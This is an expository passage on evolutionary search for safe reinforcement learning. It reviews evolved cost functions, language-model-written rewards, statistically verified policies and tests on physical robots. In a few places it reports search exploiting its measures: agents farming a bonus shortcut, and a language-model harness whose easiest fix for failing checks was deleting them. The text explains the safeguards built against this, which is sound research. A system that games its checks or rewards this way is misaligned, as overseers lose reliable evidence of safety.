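Evolution can also search for the reward or cost function that a gradient method uses to train a policy, instead of searching for the policy directly. A simple version tries several penalty weights and keeps the one that led to the best policy. The search can also change what the penalty depends on, such as a robot's distance from a hazard.

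The search has two levels:

1. The outer search proposes a set of reward or cost functions.
2. A gradient method trains a new policy on each of them.
3. The designer tests each trained policy and measures its reward and safety by the rules of the original task.
4. The outer search keeps the functions that led to the best policies, changes them a little and returns to step 2.

The third step has to use the original rules. If the search scored each policy by its own evolved penalty, a penalty of zero everywhere would score best.

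### Why a cost limit of zero still leaves violations

*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) used this approach to eliminate violations in Safety Gym. CPO and PPO with an adjustable penalty weight both brought the average cost down to about 0.5 when that was the limit, but both still had violations after training converged when the limit was zero.

One reason is that the average cost oscillates around the limit. Cost can't be negative, so any departure from a limit of zero is a violation. One remedy is to set the limit below zero. No policy can meet a limit of −1, so CPO ignores the reward and only reduces the cost. This brought violations to zero, but with a much lower return. A negative limit made little difference to PPO with an adjustable weight.

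Another possible reason is that the usual cost stays at zero until the robot is inside a hazard. He and colleagues tried a cost for every step that brought the robot closer to the nearest hazard. With this cost, PPO with an adjustable weight came close to zero violations and still earned a satisfactory return, while CPO soon stopped violating the constraint but lost much of its return. None of their other hand-designed cost functions achieved both zero violations and a good return.

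### Evolving the cost function

AutoCost keeps the original cost $c$ and adds an evolved cost $c_\phi$, where $\phi$ is a list of adjustable numbers. The search solves

$$\min_\phi \; J_c(\pi_\phi), \quad\text{where}\quad \pi_\phi = \arg\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \;\text{ subject to }\; J_{c+c_\phi}(\pi) \le 0.$$

The learner tries to keep the sum of the original and evolved costs at zero, while the outer search uses only the original cost of the trained policy. The evolved cost comes from a neural network with 41 weights, whose only inputs are the sensors that detect hazards or obstacles.

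The search started with 50 random networks. For each one, He and colleagues trained one policy with CPO and another with PPO and an adjustable weight, using the Point robot in a Goal task. They averaged the original costs of the two policies and kept the five networks with the lowest average. If more than five networks led to zero violations, they kept the five of these with the highest return. To make the next generation, they copied the networks they had kept and either added random noise to the weights or multiplied them by a random factor.

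This selection rule is close to Deb's feasible-first ranking with a cost limit of zero. It selects on expected cost rather than the probability of a violation, but the two measures agree at zero. The designer doesn't have to set a penalty weight, but must still choose the population size, the mutation size and the network's sensor inputs.

In the first generation, no cost network led to zero violations. By the seventh, several did. Tairan He and colleagues took the one with the highest return and used it on other tasks without searching again. With the evolved cost, both learners reached zero violations in all four tasks with the Point robot, which had to reach a goal or push a box among hazards or pillars. Neither did so without it. The evolved cost also lowered their returns.

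Both learners also reached zero violations with the wheeled Car robot. On the four-legged Doggo, only PPO did so, while CPO failed to earn a meaningful return with or without the evolved cost. The paper's summary that policies reached zero violations in all environments is therefore true on Doggo only for PPO. "Zero violations" here means that the measured average cost was zero over a finite number of rollouts, which can't rule out rare violations.

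The evolved cost also penalises positions next to a hazard, which creates a buffer around it. The learners never reduced the total cost to zero, but the original cost did reach zero. If a learner's average total cost stays at 0.4 and only the hazards carry a cost, the robot is still entering them. If a strip around each hazard also carries a cost, the robot can incur the whole 0.4 in the strip without entering a hazard.

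A designer could draw such a buffer by hand. He and colleagues tried margins of 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 3 times the original size. The largest margin also led to zero violations, but the evolved cost gave a much higher return. This comparison is biased towards evolution, which could choose from hundreds of trained policies, while only four hand-drawn buffers were tried, none of them between 1.75 and 3. However, the evolved cost needs only sensor readings, whereas a hand-drawn buffer requires the hazard's size and its exact distance from the robot.

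### Rewards written by a language model

A newer approach has a language model write the reward function as code. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a simulated robot crossing a 12-metre-square space among up to 20 people, who avoid one another but not the robot. A rollout ends when the robot reaches its goal, hits someone or runs out of time. If a collision counts as the violation, the collision rate is the violation probability.

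The search starts from a simple reward that gives 10 points for reaching the goal, −20 for a collision and a small amount for movement at other times. It then has three stages:

1. The language model writes eight reward functions and revises them over ten generations, without any policy training. The software has 100 recorded scenarios with ten routes each, and ranks the routes by success, then progress, then collisions. A reward function scores well if it puts the routes in a similar order.
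2. In each of 16 rounds, the software trains a small policy on each reward function for 8,000 steps and tests it in 50 rollouts. The language model reads the results and edits the code.
3. In each of three further rounds, the software trains a full-sized policy for ten million steps and tests it in 500 rollouts. The language model edits the code again and finally ranks the candidates.

The later stages have no fitness formula, so the trade-off between reward and safety depends on how the language model judges the results. These include the success rate, travel time, path length, the robot's closest distance to people and the share of time it spends where people are about to walk. They don't include the collision rate, so they don't directly show whether a failed run ended in a collision or a timeout.

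The table compares EvoNav with a hand-written reward and two other methods in which a language model writes the reward. All four used the same policy network and training method. The people in these tests could change their destinations during a run.

| Source of the reward | Success | Collision | Timeout | Time in people's predicted paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written (CrowdNav++) | 89.35% | 7.88% | 2.77% | 4.18% |
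| Eureka | 86.71% | 10.03% | 3.26% | 7.26% |
| CARD | 91.35% | 6.12% | 2.53% | 7.20% |
| EvoNav | 93.22% | 4.47% | 2.31% | 7.71% |

EvoNav had the lowest collision rate, but still hit someone in about one run in 22. Its lead over the hand-written reward was smaller when people kept their original destinations (4.01% versus 4.88%).

The last column shows that EvoNav's robot spent almost twice as much time in people's predicted paths as the robot with the hand-written reward, although it collided less often. This happened even though the language model received the time in people's paths as feedback but did not receive the collision rate.

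The collision rate fell from 7.60% after the first stage to 5.85% after the second and 4.47% after the third. The third stage raised the success rate by only 0.3 percentage points because timeouts increased from 1.35% to 2.31%. Zhao and colleagues describe the full method as the best on all measures, but it had more timeouts than the version that stopped after the second stage.

The size of EvoNav's advantage over the hand-written reward is also uncertain. The hand-written reward has a success rate of 89.35% in the main comparison but 84.3% in a comparison of different language models, a gap larger than EvoNav's lead of 3.9 percentage points. With two of the five language models, the evolved rewards had success rates of 86.2% and 88.5%, which beat only the lower baseline figure.

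EvoNav's reward code still contains penalty weights, and the language model sets their values, but people can read the code. Zhao and colleagues found that the evolved rewards penalised the robot more as it got closer to people, much like AutoCost's buffer, and put more weight on heading straight for the goal as the goal got nearer.

### What each candidate costs

Searching for cost functions takes more rollouts than searching for policies directly, because each candidate cost function has to be tested by training a policy with it. AutoCost trained two policies for each of 50 candidates per generation, or 700 policies over seven full generations. If each policy trained for ten million steps, as in the original Safety Gym experiments with Point and Car, the search would take seven million rollouts. A direct search with 100 policies and ten rollouts per policy could run for 7,000 generations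 on the same budget. ACERL, the evolution strategy for factory vehicles, used 32,768 rollouts for its entire search, although on a different kind of task.

EvoNav's first two stages avoid most of this computation. If all eight candidates go through all three final rounds, the search trains 24 full-sized policies, compared with 232 if it trained full-sized policies in every round of every stage. Zhao and colleagues put EvoNav's total at 9.2 GPU hours and $4.81, compared with 36 hours and $18.02 for CARD.

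This saving is useful only if the early tests identify the right candidates. As evidence that they do, Zhao and colleagues show that scores have similar distributions at all three stages. But different candidates could do well at each stage even if the distributions were the same, so comparing candidates' rankings across stages would be better evidence.

In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) address the same problem by trying to propose better candidates. They note that training one policy can take hours in robotics, and a full reward search can take hundreds. Their language-model agent can consult the full record of earlier attempts, including failures, before it writes new reward functions. Over ten tasks with two robot hands, it averaged a 92% success rate after 128 candidates, compared with 79% for the best of five other methods. The search selected candidates for task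 success, not safety. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their text-only records can fail to show when a policy earns a high score through unnatural movements.

Neither AutoCost nor EvoNav compares its method with direct evolution of policy weights, so it isn't clear which approach gives better policies for the same amount of computation. Searching for a cost function may have two advantages. The result can be reused, as He and colleagues did on new tasks and robots, and measuring safety accurately adds relatively little computation. If training takes 10,000 rollouts, the 459 rollouts needed to check a 1% limit on violation probability add less than 5%. In a direct search with ten rollouts per policy, the same check would require about 46 times as many rollouts for each evaluation.

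Training involves randomness, so the same cost function may produce a safe policy in one run and an unsafe one in the next. Even a precise measurement of one trained policy therefore doesn't show how reliably the cost function produces safe policies. Finding that out requires more training runs.

### A searched reward that fell on retesting

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, shows how much this randomness can matter, though the study is about learning tasks rather than avoiding violations. Agents in small grid worlds had to find keys and open doors, and Metoyer searched for a bonus that, added to the task reward, would help them learn.

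The bonus depends on four kinds of event: seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, and opening or closing something. Each event has a "need" $h_k$ that starts at 0.5 and falls when the event happens. At each step, the agent earns the fall in

$$V = \sum_k w_k h_k^2.$$

For example, one evolved bonus assigned a weight of 0.632 to picking up an object. The first pickup in a rollout reduced the need to zero and earned $0.632 \times 0.5^2 \approx 0.16$. This need never refilled, so later pickups earned nothing. For each event, the search could adjust the weight, how far the need fell and how fast it refilled, 12 numbers in all.

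Metoyer compared CMA-ES, an evolution strategy, with random search. Each method tried 120 bonuses, and each bonus had three training runs on each of two tasks. A bonus's score was its average success rate over training. The best three bonuses from each method then each had ten new training runs per task. The experiment took 1,560 training runs of about two million steps each.

| Search method | Score during the search | Score on retesting |
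|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random search | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random search | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random search | 0.510 | 0.619 |

On retesting, all three CMA-ES bonuses did worse and all three from random search did better, completely reversing the order of the two methods. Selection of lucky results can explain why the CMA-ES scores fell, but not why the random search scores rose. The new random seeds may also have made training easier or harder for some bonuses. Metoyer didn't test either explanation.

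### The shortcut

Metoyer then tested the winning CMA-ES bonus on a task that the search had never used. Over 20 training runs, agents trained with it scored 0.457 on average, compared with 0.298 for the winner from random search and 0.004 for agents with no bonus. The bonus therefore helped beyond the tasks it evolved on, although this is only one new task. A hand-designed bonus for picking up the key and opening the locked door scored higher, at 0.768.

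In a final test, Metoyer added a shortcut to one of the original tasks. The grid worlds have an action that normally does nothing. Metoyer made it set all the needs to zero, which gave the agent the whole remaining bonus at once. The task was otherwise unchanged, and agents could still solve it and earn the usual reward.

| Result | Without the shortcut | With the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.829 | 0.136 |
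| Training runs that solved the task | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Average bonus per rollout (maximum 0.640) | 0.592 | 0.637 |

The bonus was meant to guide agents towards keys and doors, but the shortcut let them earn it without touching either. They collected almost the maximum bonus, yet most training runs failed to solve the task. They also scored lower than agents with no bonus, which scored 0.286, though that comparison used different random seeds and Metoyer hadn't planned a statistical test for it.

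Near the end of training, the agents used the shortcut in 7.9% of steps, while an agent choosing at random among the seven actions would use it in 14.3%. Their actions remained much more random than those of agents without the shortcut. The stronger evidence of failure is that they earned nearly all the bonus but rarely solved the task.

Metoyer predicted the collapse before running the test, because the bonus's positive weights meant the shortcut would be rewarded. The test covers one bonus, one task and a shortcut with no downside. It shows that an evolved reward can fail this way, but not how often.

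An evolved safety cost could have a similar weakness. AutoCost's network takes distance-sensor readings as input, so a glass wall that those sensors can't detect would have no buffer around it. If the search environments had no glass walls, the search could not have selected against this failure.

### Why the safety score needs an independent test

A policy can have a good safety score because it is safe, because it was lucky in the rollouts used to score it, or because the measurement misses its violations. Scoring it again on new rollouts addresses luck but doesn't fix a faulty measurement.

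Suppose a robot records a collision only when something presses its front bumper. A search that minimises recorded collisions may find a policy that drives backwards and hits things with its rear. The policy could then complete 459 new rollouts without a recorded violation and pass the 1% test at 99% confidence, even if it hit something in every rollout, because the test bounds only the probability of a recorded collision. An independent test needs another way to detect collisions, such as an overhead camera whose results the search never used.

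Ordinary measurement errors become more dangerous when a search selects on them. If one policy in a thousand drives backwards, the faulty bumper barely changes the average safety score of randomly chosen policies. But a search that keeps the highest-scoring policies can fill most of the next generation with that policy's offspring.

In some searches, the candidates can change the tests they must pass. *Harmony Harness*, the earlier study that evolved the software around a language model, stored some of its automatic checks in the code that evolution could edit, so the easiest way to pass a failing check was to delete it. The study therefore rejected any new version that lacked one of its parent's checks. It also kept the final security tests outside the editable code and hid them from the system while it worked. Similarly, a robot designer can keep the collision detector and its records out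 of the policy's reach.

### What separate objectives can repair

When a single score combines performance and safety, a gain in one can hide a loss in the other. *Harmony Harness* instead keeps several versions of the software, each for a different balance between the two objectives. It judges a version by its largest weighted shortfall from the best result so far on either objective. For return and violation probability, this would be

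$$\text{score} = \max\bigl(a\,(R_{\text{best}}-R),\; b\,(p-p_{\text{best}})\bigr),$$

where a lower score is better. In the earlier example with six policies, the best return was 100 and the lowest violation probability was 0. With $a = 1$ and $b = 950$, policy F scores 38, C scores 40, D scores 45 and B scores 47.5. A and E do much worse. This score can therefore select F, which no fixed penalty weight could. It still uses weights, but the search tries several combinations instead of relying on one.

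The study also measured how much of the security improvement carried over to new tasks with unfamiliar kinds of failure. The table gives the change from the original software in percentage points. Each set had 30 programming tasks, so one task accounts for about 3.3 points.

| What the search selected on | Security gain on search tasks | Security gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Working code only | +3.3 | −3.4 |
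| Security only | +13.3 | +3.3 |
| Both, in a single score | +20.0 | 0.0 |
| Both, as separate objectives (*Harmony Harness*) | +36.6 | +20.0 |

The search with a single score lost its entire gain on the new tasks, while *Harmony Harness* kept a little over half. Separate objectives may have helped, but *Harmony Harness* also separated general improvements from those meant for a particular set of tasks, and chose a different sequence of steps for each task.

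A better comparison gave the other methods these features too. Keeping the objectives separate produced secure code on 93.3% of the search tasks, compared with 73.3% for a weighted sum. For code that was both secure and working, the figures were 76.7% and 70.0%, a difference of only two tasks. A fixed safety threshold did worse, with 60.0% on both measures. According to the study, such a threshold provides no pressure for further improvement once a candidate meets it.

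Selecting on security alone raised the share of secure solutions from 56.7% to 66.7%, but the share that were both secure and working stayed at 46.7%. Similarly, a robot can improve its safety score by standing still, without doing anything useful. Keeping performance as a separate objective makes this problem visible, but it can't correct a faulty safety measure. A robot with the faulty bumper would appear on the Pareto front with a high return and a perfect safety score.

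### What held-out tests can repair

A held-out test, on cases not used in the search, can reveal that a candidate was lucky or had adapted to its search cases, but only if the test is large enough. In one small experiment, an evolved version of *Harmony Harness* succeeded on all six of its search tasks. Even if those six successes had come from a held-out test, they would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%.

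A held-out test can't reveal a failure that none of its cases trigger. Metoyer's evolved bonus passed its test on a new task and then collapsed when the shortcut appeared. More new tasks without the shortcut would not have exposed the problem. Similarly, testing a robot on thousands of new layouts would reveal little about how it handles wet floors if every floor were dry.

Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the environments used for selection. The search can then reject candidates that fail on them, but doing well on them is no longer independent evidence of safety, so the designer needs to keep other exploits and conditions for the final test. If the designer uses a failure on that test to improve the search, the test has become part of selection too, and the next candidate needs a new one.

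## Statistically verified policies and tests on physical robots

In some methods, a search proposes a controller, a separate check looks for conditions in which the controller fails, and the search then automatically trains on those conditions. Three connected studies in 2026 built this loop around an evolution strategy, and two of them tested the resulting policies on physical robots.

### Earlier search-and-verify methods

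In *Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2019), Shmarov, Bartocci and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to tune controllers for simulations of an artificial pancreas, a car engine and a set of water tanks. Their fitness function was the estimated probability of staying safe, with no reward term.

A quick mathematical test removed candidate controllers that were bound to be unstable, and a fast, approximate simulation estimated the safety of the rest. A slower simulation with guaranteed numerical accuracy then gave a 99% confidence interval for the best candidate's safety probability. If the two simulations disagreed too much, the software made the fast one more precise. If the safety probability was too low, it allowed a more complex controller.

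The artificial pancreas had to keep a patient's blood glucose within a safe range for 24 hours, with three meals of random size, in at least 95% of cases. The best controller's interval ran from 94.2% to 99.2%, so the 95% target was narrowly not guaranteed. The engine controller met its 96% target, with an interval from 96.3% to 100%. For the water tanks, giving the controllers more parameters lowered the interval from 94–99% to 90–95%. The larger search space still contained the simpler controllers, so the search must have missed better settings, even with only six parameters to choose.

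Verdier, Kochdumper and colleagues (2020), in *Formal synthesis of closed-form sampled-data controllers for nonlinear continuous-time systems*, evolved formulas instead of lists of numbers. A candidate might be $9.5x_1 + 4.2\,t\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ describe the system's state and $t$ is time. To check the best formula, the software computed a region guaranteed to contain every state the system could reach from any permitted start under any permitted disturbance. If part of that region broke the specification, the software searched for a starting state and a disturbance that caused a violation, and added them to the simulations used for evolution.

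A controller that passes this check can't fail within the model, which is a stronger guarantee than a bound on its violation probability. But the check requires the system's equations and strict limits on the disturbances. It may also reject a safe controller, because the computed region can be larger than the true one. Statistical model checking requires only a simulator, but it can't rule out failures entirely.

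### The SMC-ES loop

Curcio and colleagues published SMC-ES in July 2026. It trains and tests policies on scenarios, each with a starting state and a sequence of disturbances, such as errors in sensor readings. The policies are deterministic, so rerunning one in the same scenario gives the same rollout. The software can therefore store a failure and replay it.

The loop goes like this:

1. Draw many random scenarios and keep a small set that represents them well.
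2. Run the current policy on all the stored scenarios and pick out the worst ones.
3. Create noisy copies of the policy in pairs, adding a random vector to the weights of one copy and subtracting it from the other's. Run the copies on the worst scenarios and move the policy towards the better copy of each pair.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search stops improving. Keep the policy with the highest minimum return among those that had no violations in any stored scenario.
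5. Test that policy on fresh random scenarios. It fails if it breaks a safety limit or if its return is below the minimum from step 4, less a small tolerance.
6. If it fails, add the scenarios that caused the failures to the stored set and go back to step 2. If it passes, stop.

Since a scenario can be bad in two ways, "worst" needs a definition. Suppose the current policy has these results:

| Scenario | Return | Size of violation |
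|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | 70 | 3 |
| 4 | 85 | 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2 |

SMC-ES applies Pareto dominance in reverse, dropping a scenario if another is at least as bad on both measures and worse on one. It drops scenario 1 because scenario 2 has a lower return and a violation at least as large, and it drops scenario 4 because scenario 3 is worse on both measures. The noisy copies then run only on scenarios 2, 3 and 5, which saves simulation time.

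The fitness of each copy is an augmented Lagrangian that combines its return with the size of its violations, not their probability. In the first round, the search averages the return and violation size over the worst scenarios. In later rounds, it uses the lowest return and the largest violation.

This matters less than it would with a positive cost limit, because a policy must have zero violations in every stored scenario before it can be tested. The violation probability is used only in the test on fresh scenarios.

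A policy that passes comes with a certificate that, with 99% confidence, at most 1% of scenarios lead to a safety violation or a return below the stated minimum. An idle policy could still pass, but the designer would see from its low guaranteed return that it was useless.

The multipliers adjust during the search, so the designer does not set a penalty weight by hand. The designer still chooses other settings, including the permitted failure probability, the confidence level, the tolerance on the return, the number of stored scenarios, the size of the noise and two learning rates. Only the first three describe what the finished policy must achieve.

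### Results in simulation

Curcio and colleagues first tested SMC-ES on simulated robots that can fall over or enter another unsafe position. The table compares the return SMC-ES guaranteed with the highest published average return they found for gradient methods.

| Robot | SMC-ES, guaranteed minimum | Best gradient method, average |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 12,240 | 11,888 |
| Ant | 6,505 | 10,133 |
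| Walker2d | 6,482 | 7,397 |
| Hopper | 3,763 | 4,104 |

The table understates how well the evolved policies performed, because a guaranteed minimum is a harder standard than an average. However, the gradient results come from other papers, and some differ between papers because of software versions or chance in training. Curcio and colleagues also claim that their humanoid is guaranteed never to fall, whatever its starting state, but their certificate allows failures in up to 1% of scenarios.

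They ran the same safety test, without the return requirement, on 25 ready-made policies from a public collection, and only six passed. Policies trained with ARS, a random search method closely related to the one in SMC-ES, passed on two of three robots. Those trained with gradient methods passed in four of 22 cases. None of the policies had trained under a strict safety constraint, so the result is better evidence about ordinary training than about safe reinforcement learning.

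Six further tasks, from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, reward speed but also set a speed limit. SMC-ES verified a policy on all six. In the published results for eight constrained gradient methods, most policies had some violations, which the benchmark's cost limit of 25 allows. In two cases, a gradient method had no measured violations and a higher return than SMC-ES. In one of these, PPO with an adjustable penalty weight earned 3,025 on HalfCheetah, compared with 2,956 for SMC-ES. However, both cases had too few evaluations to rule out a violation probability of several per cent.

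With 1% noise in the sensors and motors, SMC-ES again verified a policy on every task. The guaranteed return fell from 12,240 to 10,978 on Humanoid and from 6,482 to 4,722 on Walker2d. The noisy tasks needed more training but fewer verification attempts, perhaps because the noise had already made the policies robust.

Training required a great deal of computation. The humanoid took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, equivalent to about 10,900 hours, or 15 months, on one core. The gradient methods took between 5 and 20 hours with a single graphics processor. Each added core helped less, because the software had to send the network's weights to every core. On a lighter task, going from 128 to 1,024 cores cut the time from 4.05 hours to 1.02.

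### Counting the verification attempts

The 99% confidence applies to one test of one policy, but SMC-ES keeps testing until a policy passes, which gives unsafe policies extra chances of approval. Curcio and colleagues use the same confidence level for every test and state no correction for the number of tests. Their proof applies the theorem for a single test to the final test. The published confidence is therefore slightly too high whenever earlier candidates have failed.

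The error is probably harmless in practice because the tests are longer than they need to be. Showing with 99% confidence that a policy fails in less than 1% of scenarios requires 459 rollouts without a failure, and Curcio and colleagues say their tests run well over 1,000 consecutive scenarios. A policy that fails in 1% of scenarios would get through 1,000 without a failure only 0.0043% of the time. Even after 230 attempts, the total chance of wrongly approving such a policy would be below 1%.

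### Enlarging the verified region

A certificate is more useful if it covers more starting states. A policy that can recover a drone only from a nearly level position may pass every test from that position and still crash after a gust of wind. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, August 2026) extended the method to find both a policy and the largest set of starting states for which it passes.

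Their method, Curr-ES, begins with a simplified linear model of the robot. Standard control theory gives a linear controller for this model and a region of starting states from which the controller keeps the model within its limits. The region is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one axis for each dimension of the state:

$$\Omega = \{s : s^\top P s \le 1\},$$

where $s$ is the starting state and the matrix $P$ sets the directions and lengths of the axes.

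Curr-ES first trains and verifies a neural network for this region. It then lengthens one axis, continues training on the larger region and runs a new test. If it finds a policy that passes, it keeps the larger region and moves to the next axis. If it doesn't, it restores the previous policy and stops extending that axis. The search ends when it can't extend any axis. The designer also has to choose the step size. A large step may fail where a smaller one would have succeeded, but small steps take longer.

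Curcio and colleagues tried this on two simulated systems. In Cartpole, which has a four-dimensional state, a cart moves along a rail to keep a pole balanced. The quadrotor, a drone with four rotors and a 12-dimensional state, has to fly to a given point and hover. The verified region grew to 6.14 times its original size for Cartpole and 224 times for the quadrotor.

If these numbers are ratios of volume, most of the gap between them comes from the number of dimensions. A region that is 1.57 times as long along every axis has about six times the volume in four dimensions and about 224 times in 12. The average growth per axis would then be nearly the same for both systems.

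The test draws starting states uniformly from the region, so the region's volume also affects what the certificate means. The quadrotor's original region makes up only about 0.45% of the enlarged one. A policy could fail from every state in the original region, which includes the most ordinary starting states, and still have a violation probability below 1% across the enlarged region. Passing the test on the enlarged region therefore does not establish that a policy would pass on the original one, but Curcio and colleagues report passes on both.

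The same study compared Curr-ES with four versions of SAC, a gradient method. The table gives the measured violation probability in the original and enlarged regions.

| Method | Cartpole, original | Cartpole, enlarged | Quadrotor, original | Quadrotor, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curr-ES | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SAC | 13.66% | 20.20% | 8.58% | 18.69% |
| SAC with a reward for moving towards stability | 2.57% | 7.20% | 5.26% | 14.95% |
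| SAC with an adjustable penalty weight | 2.55% | 7.06% | 47.62% | 54.05% |
| SAC added to the linear controller | 4.97% | 8.35% | 14.60% | 40.65% |

On the quadrotor, adding a safety penalty to SAC raised its violation probability from under 9% to almost 48%. An increase this large probably means the penalty was set up badly, so this result is weak evidence against penalties in general.

### The August hardware tests

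Curcio and colleagues then tested the policies on a physical cart and quadrotor without further training. They had trained one version of Curr-ES without noise and a robust version with 5% noise in the sensors and 1% in the motors. The only other controller they tested was the linear one, because none of the SAC policies had passed verification.

On the cart, each run lasted 1,000 control steps, or 20 seconds. The table shows how many steps each controller took to settle, with and without a powerful fan blowing on the equipment.

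| Starting distance from the target | Fan | Linear controller | Curr-ES | Robust Curr-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | off | 953 | 770 | 58 |
| 0.10 m | on | 922 | 910 | 72 |
| 0.20 m | off | 1,000 | 699 | 72 |
| 0.20 m | on | 969 | 948 | 86 |
| 0.28 m | off | 967 | 941 | 85 |
| 0.28 m | on | 118 | 1,000 | 62 |

The robust version settled within two seconds every time. The version without noise had also passed verification, but it took most of the run to settle. The linear controller's 118 steps in what should be its hardest case suggest that results can vary a lot between runs, so the smaller differences in the table may mean little.

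The quadrotor flew between a series of points in an indoor cage. The robust policy had the smoothest flight and the smallest average error, with and without the fan. The other evolved policy was faster but less accurate, while the linear controller was slow and failed when the fan was on.

Curcio and colleagues argue that the size of the verified region indicates how well a policy will work on a real robot. They compared the final policies with those from the first stage of training, which had passed verification only for the original region. The first-stage Cartpole policy without noise failed to balance the real pole. Neither first-stage quadrotor policy completed its course in the manufacturer's more detailed simulator. However, the final policies had also trained longer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a larger region from that of more training.

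### Very small networks

In October 2026, Cao and colleagues used the same method to find how small a verified policy can be. Small networks can run on cheap microcontrollers with only a few kilobytes of memory. The usual way to get a small network is to train a large one and compress it, but compression changes the policy, so any certificate for the original no longer applies.

Each network had two hidden layers of equal width, with 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 units per layer. The smallest Cartpole network has about 19 adjustable numbers, and the largest quadrotor network about 1,600. Cao and colleagues trained one policy for each size, for both robots and at two control rates, 50 and 100 decisions per second. They used four training methods:

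- plain evolution, in which the network controls the robot alone
- residual evolution, in which the network's output is added to that of a fixed linear controller
- SAC with an adjustable penalty weight
- a residual version of SAC with the same linear controller

A policy passed if its failure probability was at most 1%, at 99% confidence. The table shows how many of the five network sizes passed.

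| Robot and control rate | Plain evolution | Residual evolution | SAC | Residual SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, 50 per second | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Cartpole, 100 per second | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Quadrotor, 50 per second | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadrotor, 100 per second | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Plain evolution passed in 17 of 20 cases and SAC in one, a gap far too large to be due to chance. All three of plain evolution's failures were on the quadrotor, with the two smallest networks at 50 decisions per second and the smallest at 100. With only one policy per combination, the difference between three and four passes on the quadrotor means little.

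When the control rate doubled, SAC gained one pass on Cartpole and its residual version lost one. These counts don't show the difficulty that Cao and colleagues expected gradient methods to have at high control rates, where consecutive states are almost identical.

Among the quadrotor policies that passed, larger networks tended to have smaller verified regions. Cao and colleagues explain that it is harder for an evolution strategy to estimate a good direction when there are more weights to adjust. Smaller networks, which need less memory, are therefore also easier for this kind of search to improve, as long as they are large enough to control the robot.

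On a microcontroller with a 128 MHz processor, the policies needed between 0.5 and 7.5 kilobytes of storage. The slowest took 0.26 milliseconds per decision, less than 2.6% of the time available.

### Was the comparison fair?

SAC failed even though its policies faced an easier test. They only had to meet the safety limits in the original region, whereas the evolved policies also had to achieve a minimum return and pass again as the region grew.

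Evolution had far more computing power than SAC. It could use up to 1,000 processor cores, and training a quadrotor policy sometimes took more than ten hours, or over 10,000 core-hours at full capacity. Each SAC policy trained for a million steps in about three hours on one core. Longer training might not have closed the gap, because the learning curves in the August study had already levelled off. But with thousands of times more computation, a designer could also train many more SAC policies, try different penalty settings, and keep the best policy.

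Training for the evolved policies also included scenarios in which verification had found violations in earlier rounds. SAC trained on randomly varied simulations, without this feedback. A gradient method could use the same feedback, but without an experiment that tests this, it isn't clear how much of the advantage comes from the evolution strategy and how much from the feedback.

Very small networks are also hard to train with SAC. A designer could instead train a large network with SAC, compress it and verify the compressed policy, but Cao and colleagues didn't include this among their baselines. The objection that compression invalidates a certificate applies only to certificates issued before compression.

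### The verified policy that crashed

For the hardware tests, Cao and colleagues took the best verified policy from each method at each control rate. In scoring the policies, they gave equal weight to guaranteed return and to how far the verified region had grown.

On the physical cart, only the policy from plain evolution balanced the pole reliably at both 50 and 100 decisions per second. The policy from residual evolution oscillated slightly at 50 and continuously at 100. Both kinds of SAC policy were worse, even though the ones tested had passed verification in simulation.

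On the physical quadrotor, the plain evolved policy completed its course between the target points, but the residual policy crashed at both control rates. Residual evolution had looked better in simulation, where all ten of its quadrotor policies passed. At 50 decisions per second, its verified regions had grown by an average of 94% of the maximum possible, compared with 82% for plain evolution.

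This contradicts the August claim that a larger verified region predicts better performance on hardware, at least when comparing different kinds of policy. The manufacturer's more detailed simulator also ranked the policies incorrectly. The residual policy, which crashed on hardware, outperformed the plain one in that simulator.

Cao and colleagues blame the linear controller inside the residual policy. They derived it from an approximate model of the quadrotor, and it worked much worse where the real machine differed from that model. The training noise averaged to zero, so it didn't prepare the policy for consistent errors. If a real rotor always produces 10% less thrust than the model predicts, the error pushes the drone the same way at every step.

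The certificate may still have been correct, because it covers only simulated scenarios of a fixed length, not a drone with different physics or a longer flight. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees depend on the simulation's accuracy, and they plan to improve the simulation with measurements from real robots.

Physical tests this small are much better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. If both residual policies had a real failure probability of at most 1%, the chance of both crashing in one flight each would be at most one in 10,000. But one successful flight by the plain policy rules out only failure probabilities above 95%, at 95% confidence. Verifying the 1% limit on the real quadrotor at the same confidence as in simulation would take 459 flights without a violation.

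## When the trials themselves are dangerous

SMC-ES improves a policy by finding scenarios in which it fails and then training on them. A failure in simulation uses only a little computing time, but a failure in flight could destroy a real quadrotor. The search may therefore be very unsafe even if the policy it produces is safe.

Suppose a genetic algorithm tests 100 policies per generation on real equipment for 50 generations, with one rollout each. In the first generation, 40% of rollouts contain a violation, and selection cuts that share by a tenth every generation. By the last generation it is about 0.2%, which many designers would accept. But the search has by then caused

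$$100 \times 0.4 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{49}) \approx 398$$

violations, more than half of them in the first seven generations. With ten rollouts per policy, the total would be nearly 4,000.

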